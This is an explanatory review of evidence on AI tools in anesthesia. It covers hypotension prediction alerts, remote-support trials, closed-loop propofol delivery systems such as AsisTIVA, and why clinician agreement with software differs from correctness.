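In the operating room, AI advice is usually a risk score or an alarm, and the anesthesiologist may have only minutes to respond. A correct warning helps the patient only if someone notices it, finds the cause and treats it in time to prevent injury. In trials, AI systems have changed clinicians' predictions and shortened the time patients spend with low blood pressure, but they have not clearly improved patients' recovery.

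### From a pressure reading to a recovery

Suppose a monitor tracks the blood pressure of the 74-year-old woman who is having part of her colon removed. A warning does her good only if all of this happens:

1. The monitor records her pressure correctly. If its sensor sits 10 centimeters too high, the reading is about 7 millimeters of mercury (mmHg) too low and may set off an alarm for no reason.
2. The software turns the recording into an accurate score that tells the anesthesiologist something new.
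3. The alert comes early enough to be useful, but not so often that staff stop paying attention.
4. The anesthesiologist notices the alert, judges whether it is real and works out the cause.
5. The treatment fits the cause.
6. Keeping her pressure up prevents an injury that she would otherwise have had.

If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, only 26 percent of the patients whom the warning could have helped will benefit. Raising the success rate of the scoring step from 80 to 95 percent would increase that share only to 31 percent.

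### Predicting complications with and without a model

The Perioperative ORACLE trial tested whether a model's scores improve clinicians' predictions. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports that 89 anesthesiologists and nurse anesthetists reviewed the electronic records of 5,071 surgical patients. They estimated each patient's risk of dying within 30 days and of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within seven days. For some patients, they also saw machine-learning models' predictions.

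The researchers measured how closely the clinicians agreed with the models using a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose a clinician and a model each label 10 of 100 patients as high risk. Even if the labels were assigned at random, they would match for about 82 patients, because both label most patients low risk. If the labels match for 94, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. ORACLE used a weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less heavily than large ones.

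The researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to test whether either of them was right, which kappa does not show. The AUROC is the probability that the clinician gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| | Without the model | With the model |
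|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model on death (weighted kappa) | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Agreement with the model on kidney injury (weighted kappa) | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy for death (AUROC) | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| Accuracy for kidney injury (AUROC) | 0.688 | 0.734 |

The clinicians' judgments moved closer to the model's without clearly becoming more accurate. Automation bias could explain this, but so could a model that was about as accurate as the clinicians and made different mistakes. Clinicians who followed such a model would correct some of their errors and make new ones.

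The trial's conclusion that the models did not improve clinicians' performance is stronger than its data support. Only 98 patients died, so the difference in AUROC for death could plausibly range from −0.070 to 0.097. For kidney injury, which 450 patients developed, the range was −0.003 to 0.091, and a modest improvement is more likely than none.

The AUROC also measures only how well the estimates rank patients by risk. A clinician who doubled every estimate would keep the same AUROC, but a patient whose true risk is 15 percent would appear to have a 30 percent risk and might cross the threshold for treatment. The clinicians in ORACLE worked from the record alone. An anesthesiologist who has watched the patient struggle to climb onto the operating table may learn less from a model or have more reason to overrule it.

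### Advice from a control room

According to the *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement*, the researchers nested ORACLE inside TECTONICS, a much larger trial of remote support during surgery, to efficiently collect a large number of clinicians' predictions. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports the TECTONICS results for 71,927 patients at a hospital in St. Louis between July 2019 and January 2023.

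An anesthesiologist and a research coordinator, sometimes with other staff, sat in a control room with live data from every operating room. Software displayed alerts and machine-learning estimates of each patient's risk. The staff chose which anesthetic plans to review and which alerts to pass on, then sent recommendations by secure message or telephone. The team in the operating room decided what to do with them. Each day, the researchers randomly assigned every operating room to this support or to usual care.

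| Outcome | Remote support (percent) | Usual care (percent) | Relative risk (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.16) |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) |
| Acute kidney injury | 7.0 | 7.1 | 0.99 (0.92 to 1.06) |
| Delirium in intensive care | 32.6 | 32.1 | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.10) |

Much of the potential benefit never reached patients. The control room reviewed the plans of 11,812 of the 35,302 patients in the support group and passed on alerts for 2,044, or about 6 percent of the group. The team audited a random sample of its contacts with the operating rooms. The recommendations were actionable in 69 percent of those contacts, and staff followed them in 51 percent.

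Even if the alerts were very effective, their benefit would have been hard to detect in this trial. If staff acted on 51 percent of the alerts, about 1,040 patients were treated because of an alert. Suppose these patients had a 14 percent risk of kidney injury, twice the average, and treatment halved it. That would prevent about 73 cases in a group that had 2,316 cases, a 3 percent reduction, well within the trial's margin of error. The plan reviews reached more patients, so their lack of effect is stronger evidence against them.

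The hospital may also have had little room for improvement. Its clinic saw about 90 percent of patients before surgery, and its anesthesiologists each supervised few rooms at once. Many of them took turns in the control room and could apply what they learned there to patients in the usual-care group. Control room staff also had to warn the usual-care rooms of immediate dangers, so the trial could not measure the value of the most urgent warnings. A small hospital with one anesthesiologist on duty at night might benefit more, but no trial has tested this.

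### How the Hypotension Prediction Index works

A warning about one specific danger is easier to act on than a general risk score. The best-studied example is the Hypotension Prediction Index, sold by Edwards Lifesciences. It predicts low blood pressure, defined as a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) below 65 mmHg for at least a minute.

The index usually takes its data from a thin tube in an artery at the wrist, which records the pressure wave of each heartbeat. According to NYSORA, an anesthesia education organization, the software analyzes 23 features of the wave and turns them into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 20 seconds. An alarm sounds when the score reaches 85, and if the score stays there for 40 seconds, a window opens with suggested treatment. A second screen helps the anesthesiologist find the cause. For example, if the amount of blood the heart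 pumps varies widely with each breath, the patient may need fluid.

*Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* reports early results from the developers' data on 554 surgical and intensive care patients, with an AUROC of 0.95 fifteen minutes before hypotension and 0.97 five minutes before. But the developers counted only pressures above 75 mmHg as normal and left out those between 65 and 75. A pressure of 70 would therefore appear in the data almost only when it was falling toward hypotension, so the current pressure alone would have looked like an excellent predictor.

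A Hypotension Prediction Index score of 85 does not mean an 85 percent chance of hypotension, although it looks as if it does. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024), in *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension*, followed 100 patients and found that only 32 percent of alarms were correct. An anesthesiologist who treated every alarm would therefore treat about two patients needlessly for each one treated in time. That makes sense only if the benefit of a timely treatment is at least 2.1 times the harm of a needless one.

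### The index against a plain pressure alarm

Critics object that the index mostly repeats the current blood pressure, which is already on the monitor. If so, a hospital could get the same warning by setting its ordinary alarm a little above 65 mmHg.

Mulder and colleagues found strong support for this. An alarm set at 73 mmHg would have agreed with the index's alarm 97 percent of the time, though both alarms are silent for most of an operation and would often agree by chance, the problem that kappa corrects for. But the two methods also predicted hypotension in the next five minutes almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for the current pressure. An alarm at 72 mmHg was correct 33 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the index.

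*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compared the alarms on measures that matter more to an anesthesiologist, using recordings from 91 patients whose clinicians had not seen the index during surgery. The warning times are averages for the episodes each alarm predicted.

| Alarm | Warning time (minutes) | Alarms that were correct (percent) | Episodes missed (percent) |
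|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or above for 40 seconds | 2.6 | 56 | 1.1 |
| Index at 85 or above, immediate | 2.4 | 31 | 1.1 |
| Pressure below 70 mmHg | 1.8 | 32 | 1.4 |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg | 2.2 | 27 | 0.8 |
| Pressure below 75 mmHg | 3.5 | 20 | 3.0 |

The typical warning was two or three minutes, far less than the 15 minutes the index is known for. A warning that short leaves enough time to give a drug through a drip but perhaps not to find a hidden bleed.

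Most of the index's apparent advantage over a pressure alarm comes from the 40-second wait before its pop-up window appears, which filters out brief dips. Of the pop-up warnings, 56 percent were correct, but the differences largely disappeared when Rellum and colleagues also required the pressure to stay low for 40 seconds. A manufacturer could add such a delay to an ordinary monitor without machine learning.

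The index's second screen could still be useful, because a plain alarm doesn't show the cause. But most trials of the index could not separate the value of its algorithm from the value of treating earlier. In the trial reported in *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension*, clinicians treated 30 patients when the index rose above 85 and another 30 only when their pressure fell below 65 mmHg. The first group had much less hypotension. This is expected, because an index of 85 corresponds to a pressure of about 72 mmHg, while the other patients had to become hypotensive before anyone treated them.

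A Dutch trial will make the fairer comparison. In *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, Mulder, Florax and colleagues plan to randomly assign 142 patients to an alarm that sounds when the index exceeds 85 or one that sounds when mean arterial pressure drops below 72 mmHg. Both alarms come from the same monitor, and the researchers will cover part of its screen so that clinicians can't tell which one they are hearing. Clinicians may ignore either alarm. The researchers aim to show that the pressure alarm prevents hypotension about as well as the index does.

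The Dutch trial register, Onderzoek met mensen, gives another reason for this design. The index may have worked in earlier trials partly by making clinicians more attentive, and giving both groups an alarm removes that difference. The trial can show whether the algorithm is worth paying for. It can't show whether earlier warnings help patients recover, because it is too small to detect a difference in kidney injury or death and has no group with the usual alarm at 65 mmHg.

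### Less hypotension, but no fewer injuries

Early trials of the index measured blood pressure rather than recovery, and their results depended on whether clinicians acted. In a trial of 60 patients, Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues found a median of 8 minutes of hypotension in the index group and 33 minutes under standard care (*Effect of a Machine Learning–Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension*, 2020). The same year, Maheshwari and colleagues published a pilot trial of 214 patients in which the index made no difference to hypotension and half the alerts led to no treatment.

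Maheshwari's group then looked only at the alerts that clinicians had acted on and found less hypotension. This does not show that the index works when people follow it, because the clinicians chose which alerts to follow. They may have acted on the ones that were easiest to deal with, such as those with an obvious cause, and been too busy to respond when a patient was bleeding heavily.

*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), the largest trial of the index, measured kidney injury. It randomly assigned patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan to index-guided or standard care and analyzed 917 of them. In the index group, a score above 80 triggered a protocol for giving fluid or drugs. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1 percent of the index group and 7.0 percent of the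 standard-care group. Complications of any kind were slightly more common in the index group (31.9 percent versus 29.7 percent). Either difference could be due to chance.

The index did change treatment, since 89 percent of patients in that group received drugs to support their blood pressure, compared with 77 percent under standard care. But the researchers did not collect blood pressure readings or record how often clinicians followed the protocol, so nobody can tell whether the clinicians ignored the alerts, the treatment failed to raise pressure, or the higher pressure failed to protect the kidneys. Standard care was also good, and 46 percent of those patients had a monitor that measured how much blood the heart was pumping.

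The trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit. Its designers expected kidney injury to fall from 10 percent to 5 percent, a very large effect. The results are compatible with anything from 46 percent fewer cases to 49 percent more.

Pooling the trials does not add much certainty. The meta-analysis *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) combined eight trials with 1,534 patients. Patients in the index groups spent about 20 fewer minutes with low blood pressure, but there was no clear difference in kidney injury, complications, deaths or length of stay. Only four trials, with 1,310 patients, contributed to those outcomes, and 917 of the patients came from the 28-hospital trial, so the meta-analysis largely repeats that trial's results.

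The finding on hypotension is also weaker than it looks. The clinicians knew which patients had the index and may have tried harder to keep those patients' blood pressure up. In some trials, sponsors took part in the design, analysis or writing. Several of the meta-analysts have received fees from Edwards, which makes their disappointing conclusion about patients' recovery more credible.

Earlier treatment can also raise blood pressure too much. In a trial of 99 patients, *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* found less hypotension with the index, but more hypertension and more use of phenylephrine, a drug that narrows blood vessels. NYSORA describes a simulation from a 2025 review by Mukkamala in which, out of 1,000 patients, correct warnings saved 20 from injury and false alarms led to unnecessary treatment for 150, or 7.5 for each patient helped. Most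 patients would probably accept that ratio if the unnecessary treatment were a small bag of fluid, but the estimate of 20 assumes that preventing hypotension prevents injury.

### Pressure targets from a risk model

The PRETREAT trial, reported in *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery* (Kant, van Klei and colleagues, 2025), tested that assumption directly by examining whether preventing low blood pressure would leave adults less disabled after elective surgery. Unlike the index, the trial's software provided its input before the operation, and the anesthesiologist then worked without it.

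A statistical model classified each patient's risk of hypotension as low, intermediate or high. Anesthesiologists in the proactive group received a treatment guideline and a minimum mean arterial pressure of 70, 80 or 90 mmHg, matched to the patient's risk, but chose the drugs and doses themselves. Anesthesiologists treating the usual-care group did not know that their patients were in a trial, so they had no reason to change their habits.

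The detailed account by Critical Care Reviews makes it possible to follow the chain from prediction to outcome in the 3,247 patients analyzed:

| Step | Proactive group | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Anesthesiologist started a pressure-raising drug as the guideline directed (percent of patients) | 60.1 | 29.5 |
| Average pressure (mmHg) | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| Hypotension, depth multiplied by time (mmHg × minutes) | 28.5 | 70.6 |
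| Acute kidney injury (percent) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Disability after six months (0 to 100, lower is better) | 17.7 | 18.2 |

The anesthesiologists changed their practice and hypotension fell by 60 percent, but patients were no less disabled six months later. The plausible range for the difference in disability ran from 1.9 points better to 0.9 points worse, and the researchers had hoped for a 5-point improvement. They stopped the trial after enrolling 3,522 of a planned 5,000 patients because the chance of finding such a benefit had become very small.

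About 29 percent of the disability scores were missing, and most patients were at fairly low risk of serious complications. The sickest patients might still benefit. In the high-risk group, disability scores were 1.8 points lower with the proactive approach, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

One explanation is that low blood pressure is more often a sign of trouble than its cause. A weak heart can lower the pressure and also starve the kidneys of blood. A drug that narrows the blood vessels raises the pressure without making the heart pump more. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) quotes an editorial by Legrand and colleagues that questions the belief that "higher is better" for patients having high-risk surgery. The editorial also covered IMPROVE-multi, a trial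 of individual pressure targets in major abdominal surgery, which found no improvement either.

An older French trial, INPRESS, did find less organ damage when clinicians kept blood pressure close to each patient's normal level. But clinicians treated the comparison group only when systolic pressure, the peak with each heartbeat, fell below 80 mmHg, which is very low. Avoiding severe hypotension may therefore help patients even if raising an already acceptable pressure does not. That would also explain why a correct warning about a brief dip to 63 mmHg helps the patient so little.

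### When an anesthesiologist ignores an alert

Half the alerts in Maheshwari's pilot led to no treatment, and operating room clinicians in TECTONICS followed about half of the audited recommendations. Researchers often call this poor compliance and try to improve it. *Hypotension prediction index smart alerts and trends to improve compliance* (Guerra-Londono, Hand and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the index whose alerts name the most likely cause of the predicted hypotension. In 122 patients, clinicians responded to 77 percent of alerts in time and as the protocol advised.

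The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that naming the cause made the difference. A higher treatment rate is also not necessarily better. If 32 of every 100 alerts are correct and clinicians treat 77, at least 45 of those treatments are unnecessary. Even if 56 are correct, as with the pop-up in Rellum's recordings, at least 21 are unnecessary.

An anesthesiologist can have good reasons to ignore an alert. The surgeon may be pressing on a large vein and about to let go, or the anesthesiologist may have already given a drug that has yet to take effect. If the log records only "alert, no treatment," a reviewer cannot tell whether the anesthesiologist made such a judgment or missed a chance to treat the patient.

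The outcomes of ignored alerts partly show whether an anesthesiologist can recognize false alarms. Suppose 32 of 100 alerts would lead to hypotension without treatment, and the anesthesiologist ignores 50. If the anesthesiologist chose those 50 no better than chance, about 16 would be followed by hypotension. If only 4 are, the anesthesiologist is good at recognizing false alarms.

An alert is harder to judge once the anesthesiologist has acted on it. If the patient's blood pressure stays normal after a dose of phenylephrine, the drug may have prevented hypotension or the alert may have been false. To test whether the alerts help, a hospital could have the software record every alert but randomly hide some, leaving the ordinary pressure alarm on. If patients had as little hypotension after hidden alerts as after visible ones, the alerts would not be helping anesthesiologists prevent it.

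For each alert, visible or hidden, the hospital would need to record:

- the pressure and its trend over the previous few minutes;
- what the anesthesiologist had already given;
- whether anyone saw the alert, and how soon;
- what the anesthesiologist did, including deliberately waiting, and why;
- how low the pressure went afterward, and for how long;
- whether the patient later had a kidney or heart injury.

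The reason for waiting is the hardest of these to collect, because a busy anesthesiologist should not have to fill in a form. A short review of the recording after the operation would get better answers, although people tend to remember their reasons as sounder than they were.

Testing whether ignoring alerts harms patients' health would take a far larger study than testing whether it leads to low blood pressure. Detecting a fall in moderate or severe kidney injury from 7 to 6 percent would take about 19,000 patients, roughly twenty times as many as in the 28-hospital trial. TECTONICS enrolled more than that at one hospital by randomizing whole operating rooms each day, and a hospital could randomize rooms in the same way to have alerts shown or hidden.

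## Automated drug delivery under an anesthesiologist's supervision

A closed-loop pump keeps changing the dose until an anesthesiologist stops it, so the anesthesiologist has to notice when it sets a poor dose. A warning about low blood pressure, by contrast, has no effect until the anesthesiologist acts on it.

Few hospitals use devices that automate the delivery of anesthesia drugs. *Anesthesia management using ROP-1680 AsisTIVA* (Kawanishi, Yonezawa and colleagues, 2025) describes AsisTIVA, made by the Japanese company Nihon Kohden, as the only automated program to have proved both practical and commercially viable. It controls propofol, the opioid remifentanil and the muscle relaxant rocuronium. It launched in July 2023, according to *Development of Robotic Anesthesia System for Circulation Control* (2025), a report from Japan's medical research agency, AMED. Three Japanese universities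 had certification to use it when Kawanishi and colleagues wrote their paper.

### The control loop

The loop relies on the bispectral index (BIS), a score from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from brain waves recorded at the forehead. A fully awake person scores 100, and 0 means a flat recording. During general anesthesia, clinicians usually aim for a score between 40 and 60. A basic loop works like this:

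1. The anesthesiologist sets a target, such as 50.
2. The monitor measures the patient's BIS.
3. The software compares the measurement with the target.
4. It calculates a new propofol rate, checks the rate against preset limits and sends it to the pump.
5. The monitor measures the BIS again, and the cycle repeats.

The simplest rule for the fourth step is

new rate = old rate + K × (measured BIS − target BIS)

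where K determines how strongly the pump reacts. Suppose the 74-year-old woman having colon surgery is receiving 6 milligrams of propofol per kilogram per hour (mg/kg/h), and K is 0.1. The surgeon pulls on her bowel, and her BIS rises to 58. The new rate is 6 + 0.1 × (58 − 50), or 6.8 mg/kg/h. If her BIS then falls to 45, the next cycle lowers the rate by 0.5, to 6.3.

This rule tends to overshoot because propofol takes time to act on the brain, and the software keeps raising the rate while earlier increases are still taking effect. *Clinical Performance of a Bispectral Index Controlled Closed-Loop Administration System* (Schiavo, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2024) describes software called ACTIVA that addresses this with proportional-integral-derivative control, a standard engineering method. ACTIVA adjusts the dose based on the present gap between BIS and target, the gap accumulated over time,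 and how fast the gap is changing. Because it accounts for the rate of change, it limits the dose when the BIS is dropping quickly, even before the patient reaches the target.

AsisTIVA estimates the concentration of propofol in the patient's brain and plots it against the BIS while she falls asleep. It fits a curve to those points, finds the concentration that should give her a BIS of 45, and updates the curve during the operation.

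PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022), the Japanese regulator's review of AsisTIVA, describes the software's safeguards. AsisTIVA keeps each drug within its approved dose range, which for propofol is usually 4 to 10 mg/kg/h once the patient is asleep. An alarm sounds if the BIS passes a set limit or if the monitor, computer and pumps lose connection. The anesthesiologist can switch to manual control at any time. The dose limits stop the software from increasing a dose indefinitely, but 10 mg/kg/h could still be far too much for a 74-year-old with a weak heart.

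### Better control of a number

Closed-loop systems hold the bispectral index (BIS) near its target better than people do. *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Felippe and colleagues of 17 trials with 1,898 patients. Automated control increased the share of time within 10 points of the target by 17.6 percentage points, or about 21 minutes of a two-hour operation.

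Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* reports that time below a BIS of 40, which indicates overly deep anesthesia, fell by 17.2 points. Time above 60, when a patient may be too close to waking, did not change, so almost all the improvement came from avoiding overly deep anesthesia. Clinicians who adjust propofol by hand often err on the deep side because waking during surgery is disastrous, while slightly deep anesthesia usually goes unnoticed. The two groups received similar amounts of propofol, which suggests that the pumps mainly improved its timing.

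These trials measure how well the loop controls its target number, usually using readings from the same sensor that guides the loop. If that sensor reads 10 points too high, the loop can hold the displayed BIS at 50 while the patient's correct score is 40, and the trial would still record excellent control.

The trial behind AsisTIVA's approval, reported by Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues (2023) in *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, compared automatic control in 59 patients with manual control in 60. Besides measuring the BIS, the researchers judged pain relief by the absence of sudden rises in blood pressure and heart rate.

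| | Automatic | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate sedation (percent of operating time) | 96.4 | 89.9 |
| Adequate pain relief | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Adequate muscle relaxation | 90.8 | 72.3 |
| All three at once | 87.2 | 65.2 |
| Minutes from stopping propofol to opening eyes | 9.4 | 8.4 |

Most of the 22-point lead on the combined measure comes from muscle relaxation, which Nagata and colleagues consider less important than sedation and pain relief. Many operations do not need a constant level of muscle relaxation. Patients under automatic control took a minute longer to wake, though that could be due to chance. In the meta-analysis, automated control shortened the time to extubation (removal of the breathing tube) by an average of 1.7 minutes, which is convenient for a busy operating room but a small benefit for the patient.

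Avoiding overly deep anesthesia may help prevent delirium. *Perioperative neurocognitive disorders in older patients* summarizes a trial by Evered and colleagues in which 19 percent of patients kept at a BIS of 50 developed delirium, compared with 28 percent of those kept at 35, the deeper level. But the same review cites an analysis that found no significant link between depth of anesthesia and older patients' long-term cognition or survival. The Balanced Anaesthesia Study also found no difference in deaths between the same two BIS levels, according to *Duration Versus Magnitude of BIS-Measured EEG Suppression and Postoperative Recovery Patterns*.

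Even if Evered's result is right, a closed loop changes anesthetic depth much less than that trial did. If the risk of delirium rises in proportion to the time a patient spends too deeply anesthetized, reducing that time by 17.2 percentage points would prevent about 1.5 cases per 100 patients, or about 17 percent of the trial's 9-point difference. Detecting a fall in delirium from 20 to 18.5 percent would take about 22,000 patients, more than ten times the number in all 17 trials combined.

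### When the signal misleads

Current from an electric scalpel can interfere with the BIS signal, and so can muscle activity in the forehead. When AsisTIVA detects that the signal is unreliable, it gradually raises its target for propofol. It also keeps the target above a minimum, and because of this one patient in the trial spent long periods below a BIS of 35. The designers chose these defaults to keep patients from waking during surgery. Raising the target could be wrong for the woman with a weak heart, because during ten minutes of interference she would receive more and more of a drug that lowers her blood pressure, with no evidence that she needs it.

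Interference that looks like a valid reading is more dangerous. If her correct BIS is 45 but the monitor displays 70, the simple rule raises her propofol rate by 2 mg/kg/h when it should lower it by 0.5. Two such cycles would raise the rate from 6 mg/kg/h to the limit of 10.

Some drugs can make the BIS an unreliable measure of sedation even when the signal is clean. Ketamine, which anesthesiologists often give for pain, can raise the BIS without bringing the patient closer to waking. If the woman's BIS rises from 48 to 62 after a dose of ketamine, the pump gives more propofol and her blood pressure falls. An anesthesiologist who gave the ketamine knows why the score rose and can switch to manual control before the pump responds. The sedative remimazolam causes a similar problem. *The delirium dichotomy of remimazolam* explains that the BIS can be considerably higher with remimazolam than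 with propofol at the same depth of sedation, so a clinician who reads the score in the usual way may underestimate how sedated the patient is.

PMDA asked Nihon Kohden what would happen if hospitals combined AsisTIVA with drugs outside its trial. The company replied that the software would compensate by reducing the propofol if another painkiller lowered the BIS. This works when a drug that deepens anesthesia also lowers the BIS, which ketamine may not do. The regulator accepted that the immediate risk of a wrong dose was low, but it found no evidence that such combinations were safe and required a warning to clinicians.

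The BIS cannot measure some other faults. Before one patient's intubation in the AsisTIVA trial, the team found that someone had set up the remifentanil and rocuronium pumps in reverse order. The software could calculate both doses correctly and still deliver the wrong drugs. If a drip comes loose under the surgical drapes, the pump displays a normal dose while the propofol soaks into the sheet. The BIS then rises and the software increases the dose, so someone has to check the patient's arm.

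A second loop could make such faults harder to spot. AMED reports a 127-patient trial in which a system that automatically adjusts fluids and blood-pressure drugs was no worse than manual control at managing blood pressure, by the trial's standard. If a hospital ran it alongside AsisTIVA and a false BIS reading led to too much propofol, the second system would counter the fall in pressure with another drug. Both doses could climb while the blood pressure on the screen stayed normal, so the anesthesiologist would have to watch the doses as closely as the patient's vital signs.

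Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Massachusetts General Hospital are working on a better signal for controlling the dose. Orenstein's *Anesthesia technology precisely controls unconsciousness in animal tests* describes a system that adjusts propofol every 20 seconds, using a band of brain activity the team had linked to the firing of nerve cells. The system kept that activity close to the target in nine sessions, but the tests involved only two animals and used recordings from inside the brain. A version for patients would need an equivalent signal from the scalp.

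### Taking over from the machine

An anesthesiologist who adjusts a drug by hand has regular reasons to think about the dose. *Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (2026) examined the records of 1,008 patients at six Chinese hospitals, in which anesthesiologists changed the propofol rate about six times per operation, or roughly once every 12 minutes. A closed-loop system makes those changes automatically, and the anesthesiologist is left to watch for a failure that may not occur for months.

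PMDA expects the anesthesiologist to recognize when the software can no longer manage the patient, understand what doses it has been giving, and switch to manual control. Switching is easy, but understanding the doses may be much harder after an hour of watching. A propofol rate of 9 mg/kg/h could mean that the surgery is painful, the BIS reading is false, or the drip is leaking. An anesthesiologist who had raised the rate by hand would remember why, but one who takes over from the software may have to work it out from the recorded trends while the patient's blood pressure is falling.

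Aviation has had this problem for decades. *Flight rules for clinical AI* describes how automation can erode both manual skill and awareness of what is happening, citing the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco. The pilots wrongly believed the automatic throttle was maintaining their speed, and the plane hit a seawall short of the runway. An anesthesiologist could similarly believe a pump was running automatically after switching it to manual during a burst of interference and forgetting to switch it back. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* notes that anesthesiologists still have to change modes by hand, and presents automating some of those changes using video of the operating room as a goal. This would reduce forgotten switches but add mode changes that the anesthesiologist did not make and might not notice.

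There is little direct evidence from anesthesia. AHRQ PSNet's *Automation failures and patient safety* summarizes a review of automation failures in anesthesiology that recommends training clinicians and having them demonstrate their competence. The closest simulation research concerns record keeping. *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping* cites earlier work in which anesthetists stayed just as vigilant when a machine or an assistant kept the record. This is only mildly reassuring about pumps, because clinicians who don't have to keep records can spend more time watching the patient, but they have less reason to follow the dose when a pump controls it.

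Researchers could use a simulator to test how well anesthesiologists take over from a closed loop. They could randomly assign anesthesiologists to manage the same 90-minute operation by hand or with a closed loop, then introduce a false BIS reading of 70. They would measure how long each anesthesiologist took to doubt the reading, whether they could state the current propofol rate without looking, and how low the blood pressure went. A third group could state the dose and the reason for it every ten minutes, to test whether a small regular task keeps people ready to intervene.

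### Why agreement with anesthesiologists is not correctness

The Chinese study tested software called ZW-AA-001, which recommends doses and leaves the anesthesiologist to give them. The researchers ran it on the records of past operations and compared its recommendations with what the anesthesiologists had done. A recommendation counted as a match if it concerned the same drug and fell within a five-minute window. The software recommended 7,630 changes, the anesthesiologists made 6,694, and 6,060 matched:

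agreement = 6,060 / (6,694 + 7,630 − 6,060) = 73.3 percent

This figure counts a match even when the software called for more propofol and the anesthesiologist gave less. Only 68.6 percent of the matched propofol changes were in the same direction, and the other 1,717 were in opposite directions. If those 1,717 are counted as disagreements, the same formula gives about 44 percent.

| Drug and purpose | Given by anesthesiologists | Recommended by software | Matched | Agreement (percent) |
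|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol, any change in rate | 5,996 | 5,463 | 5,463 | 91.1 |
| Atropine, for a slow heart | 99 | 172 | 49 | 22.1 |
| Ephedrine, for low blood pressure | 132 | 481 | 91 | 17.4 |
| Urapidil, for high blood pressure | 460 | 1,509 | 452 | 29.8 |

Every propofol change the software made matched one by an anesthesiologist, which is surprising if the program ran independently. The study may have compared propofol decisions only around the times when anesthesiologists acted. But it also left out the long periods when the software and the anesthesiologists both correctly did nothing, and including them would have raised agreement.

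For urapidil, the software recommended nearly all the doses that anesthesiologists gave and another 1,057 that they didn't. One of its rules called for the drug whenever systolic pressure exceeded 130 mmHg. A patient whose systolic pressure is normally 150 would meet that rule at 135, which is already below her usual level. For atropine, the software recommended only about half the doses that anesthesiologists gave. It didn't recommend the drug until the heart rate dropped to 45, and some anesthesiologists may have acted sooner because they could see the rate falling.

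The software may have been more proactive and followed guidelines more strictly, as the researchers suggest, but the PRETREAT trial gives reason to doubt that earlier treatment of blood pressure helps patients recover.

The study could not determine whether the software or the anesthesiologists were right when they disagreed. Because the anesthesiologists' decisions served as the standard, the software scored better when it repeated their mistakes and worse when it avoided them. Nobody carried out its recommendations, so each new reading reflected only the anesthesiologist's treatment. To avoid hindsight bias, the researchers chose not to have experts judge the disagreements. A panel that did not know who or what had made each decision could have reviewed a sample, starting with the cases in which one decision was to deepen anesthesia and the other was to lighten it.

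There is also some doubt about whether the test data were separate from the data used to develop the software. The paper says the development database covered more than 1,000 patients and 6,000 interventions, similar to the numbers in the study itself, but it also says that training and validation used separate data. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the software.

### The Sedasys machine

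Nihon Kohden first proposed the name "Robotic Anesthesia Software" for its product. PMDA objected that this might suggest the software replaces anesthesiologists, and the final name describes software for "assisting" intravenous anesthesia. PMDA also doubted that the product would shorten anesthesiologists' working hours, since an anesthesiologist must supervise it throughout.

Johnson & Johnson had tried to save more of that time with Sedasys, whose rise and fall were discussed in a KevinMD podcast (2024). The machine gave propofol to healthy adults having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper digestive tract, so the endoscopy team could sedate them without an anesthesiologist in the room. It monitored breathing and oxygen, prompted patients to squeeze a handset to show they were still responsive, and could reduce or stop the propofol by itself if they became too sedated. The US Food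 and Drug Administration rejected it in 2010 and approved it in 2013 for minimal to moderate sedation.

Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 because of weak sales, so its withdrawal is weak evidence about whether the machine was safe. The restrictions on its use probably made it hard to sell. A clinic still needed anesthesia staff for sicker patients and for anyone who wanted deeper sedation, and the machine saved less money if those staff were already in the building. A hospital considering AsisTIVA, by contrast, has to justify the cost through better care, because it pays for both the software and the anesthesiologist.

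### What the anesthesiologist still decides

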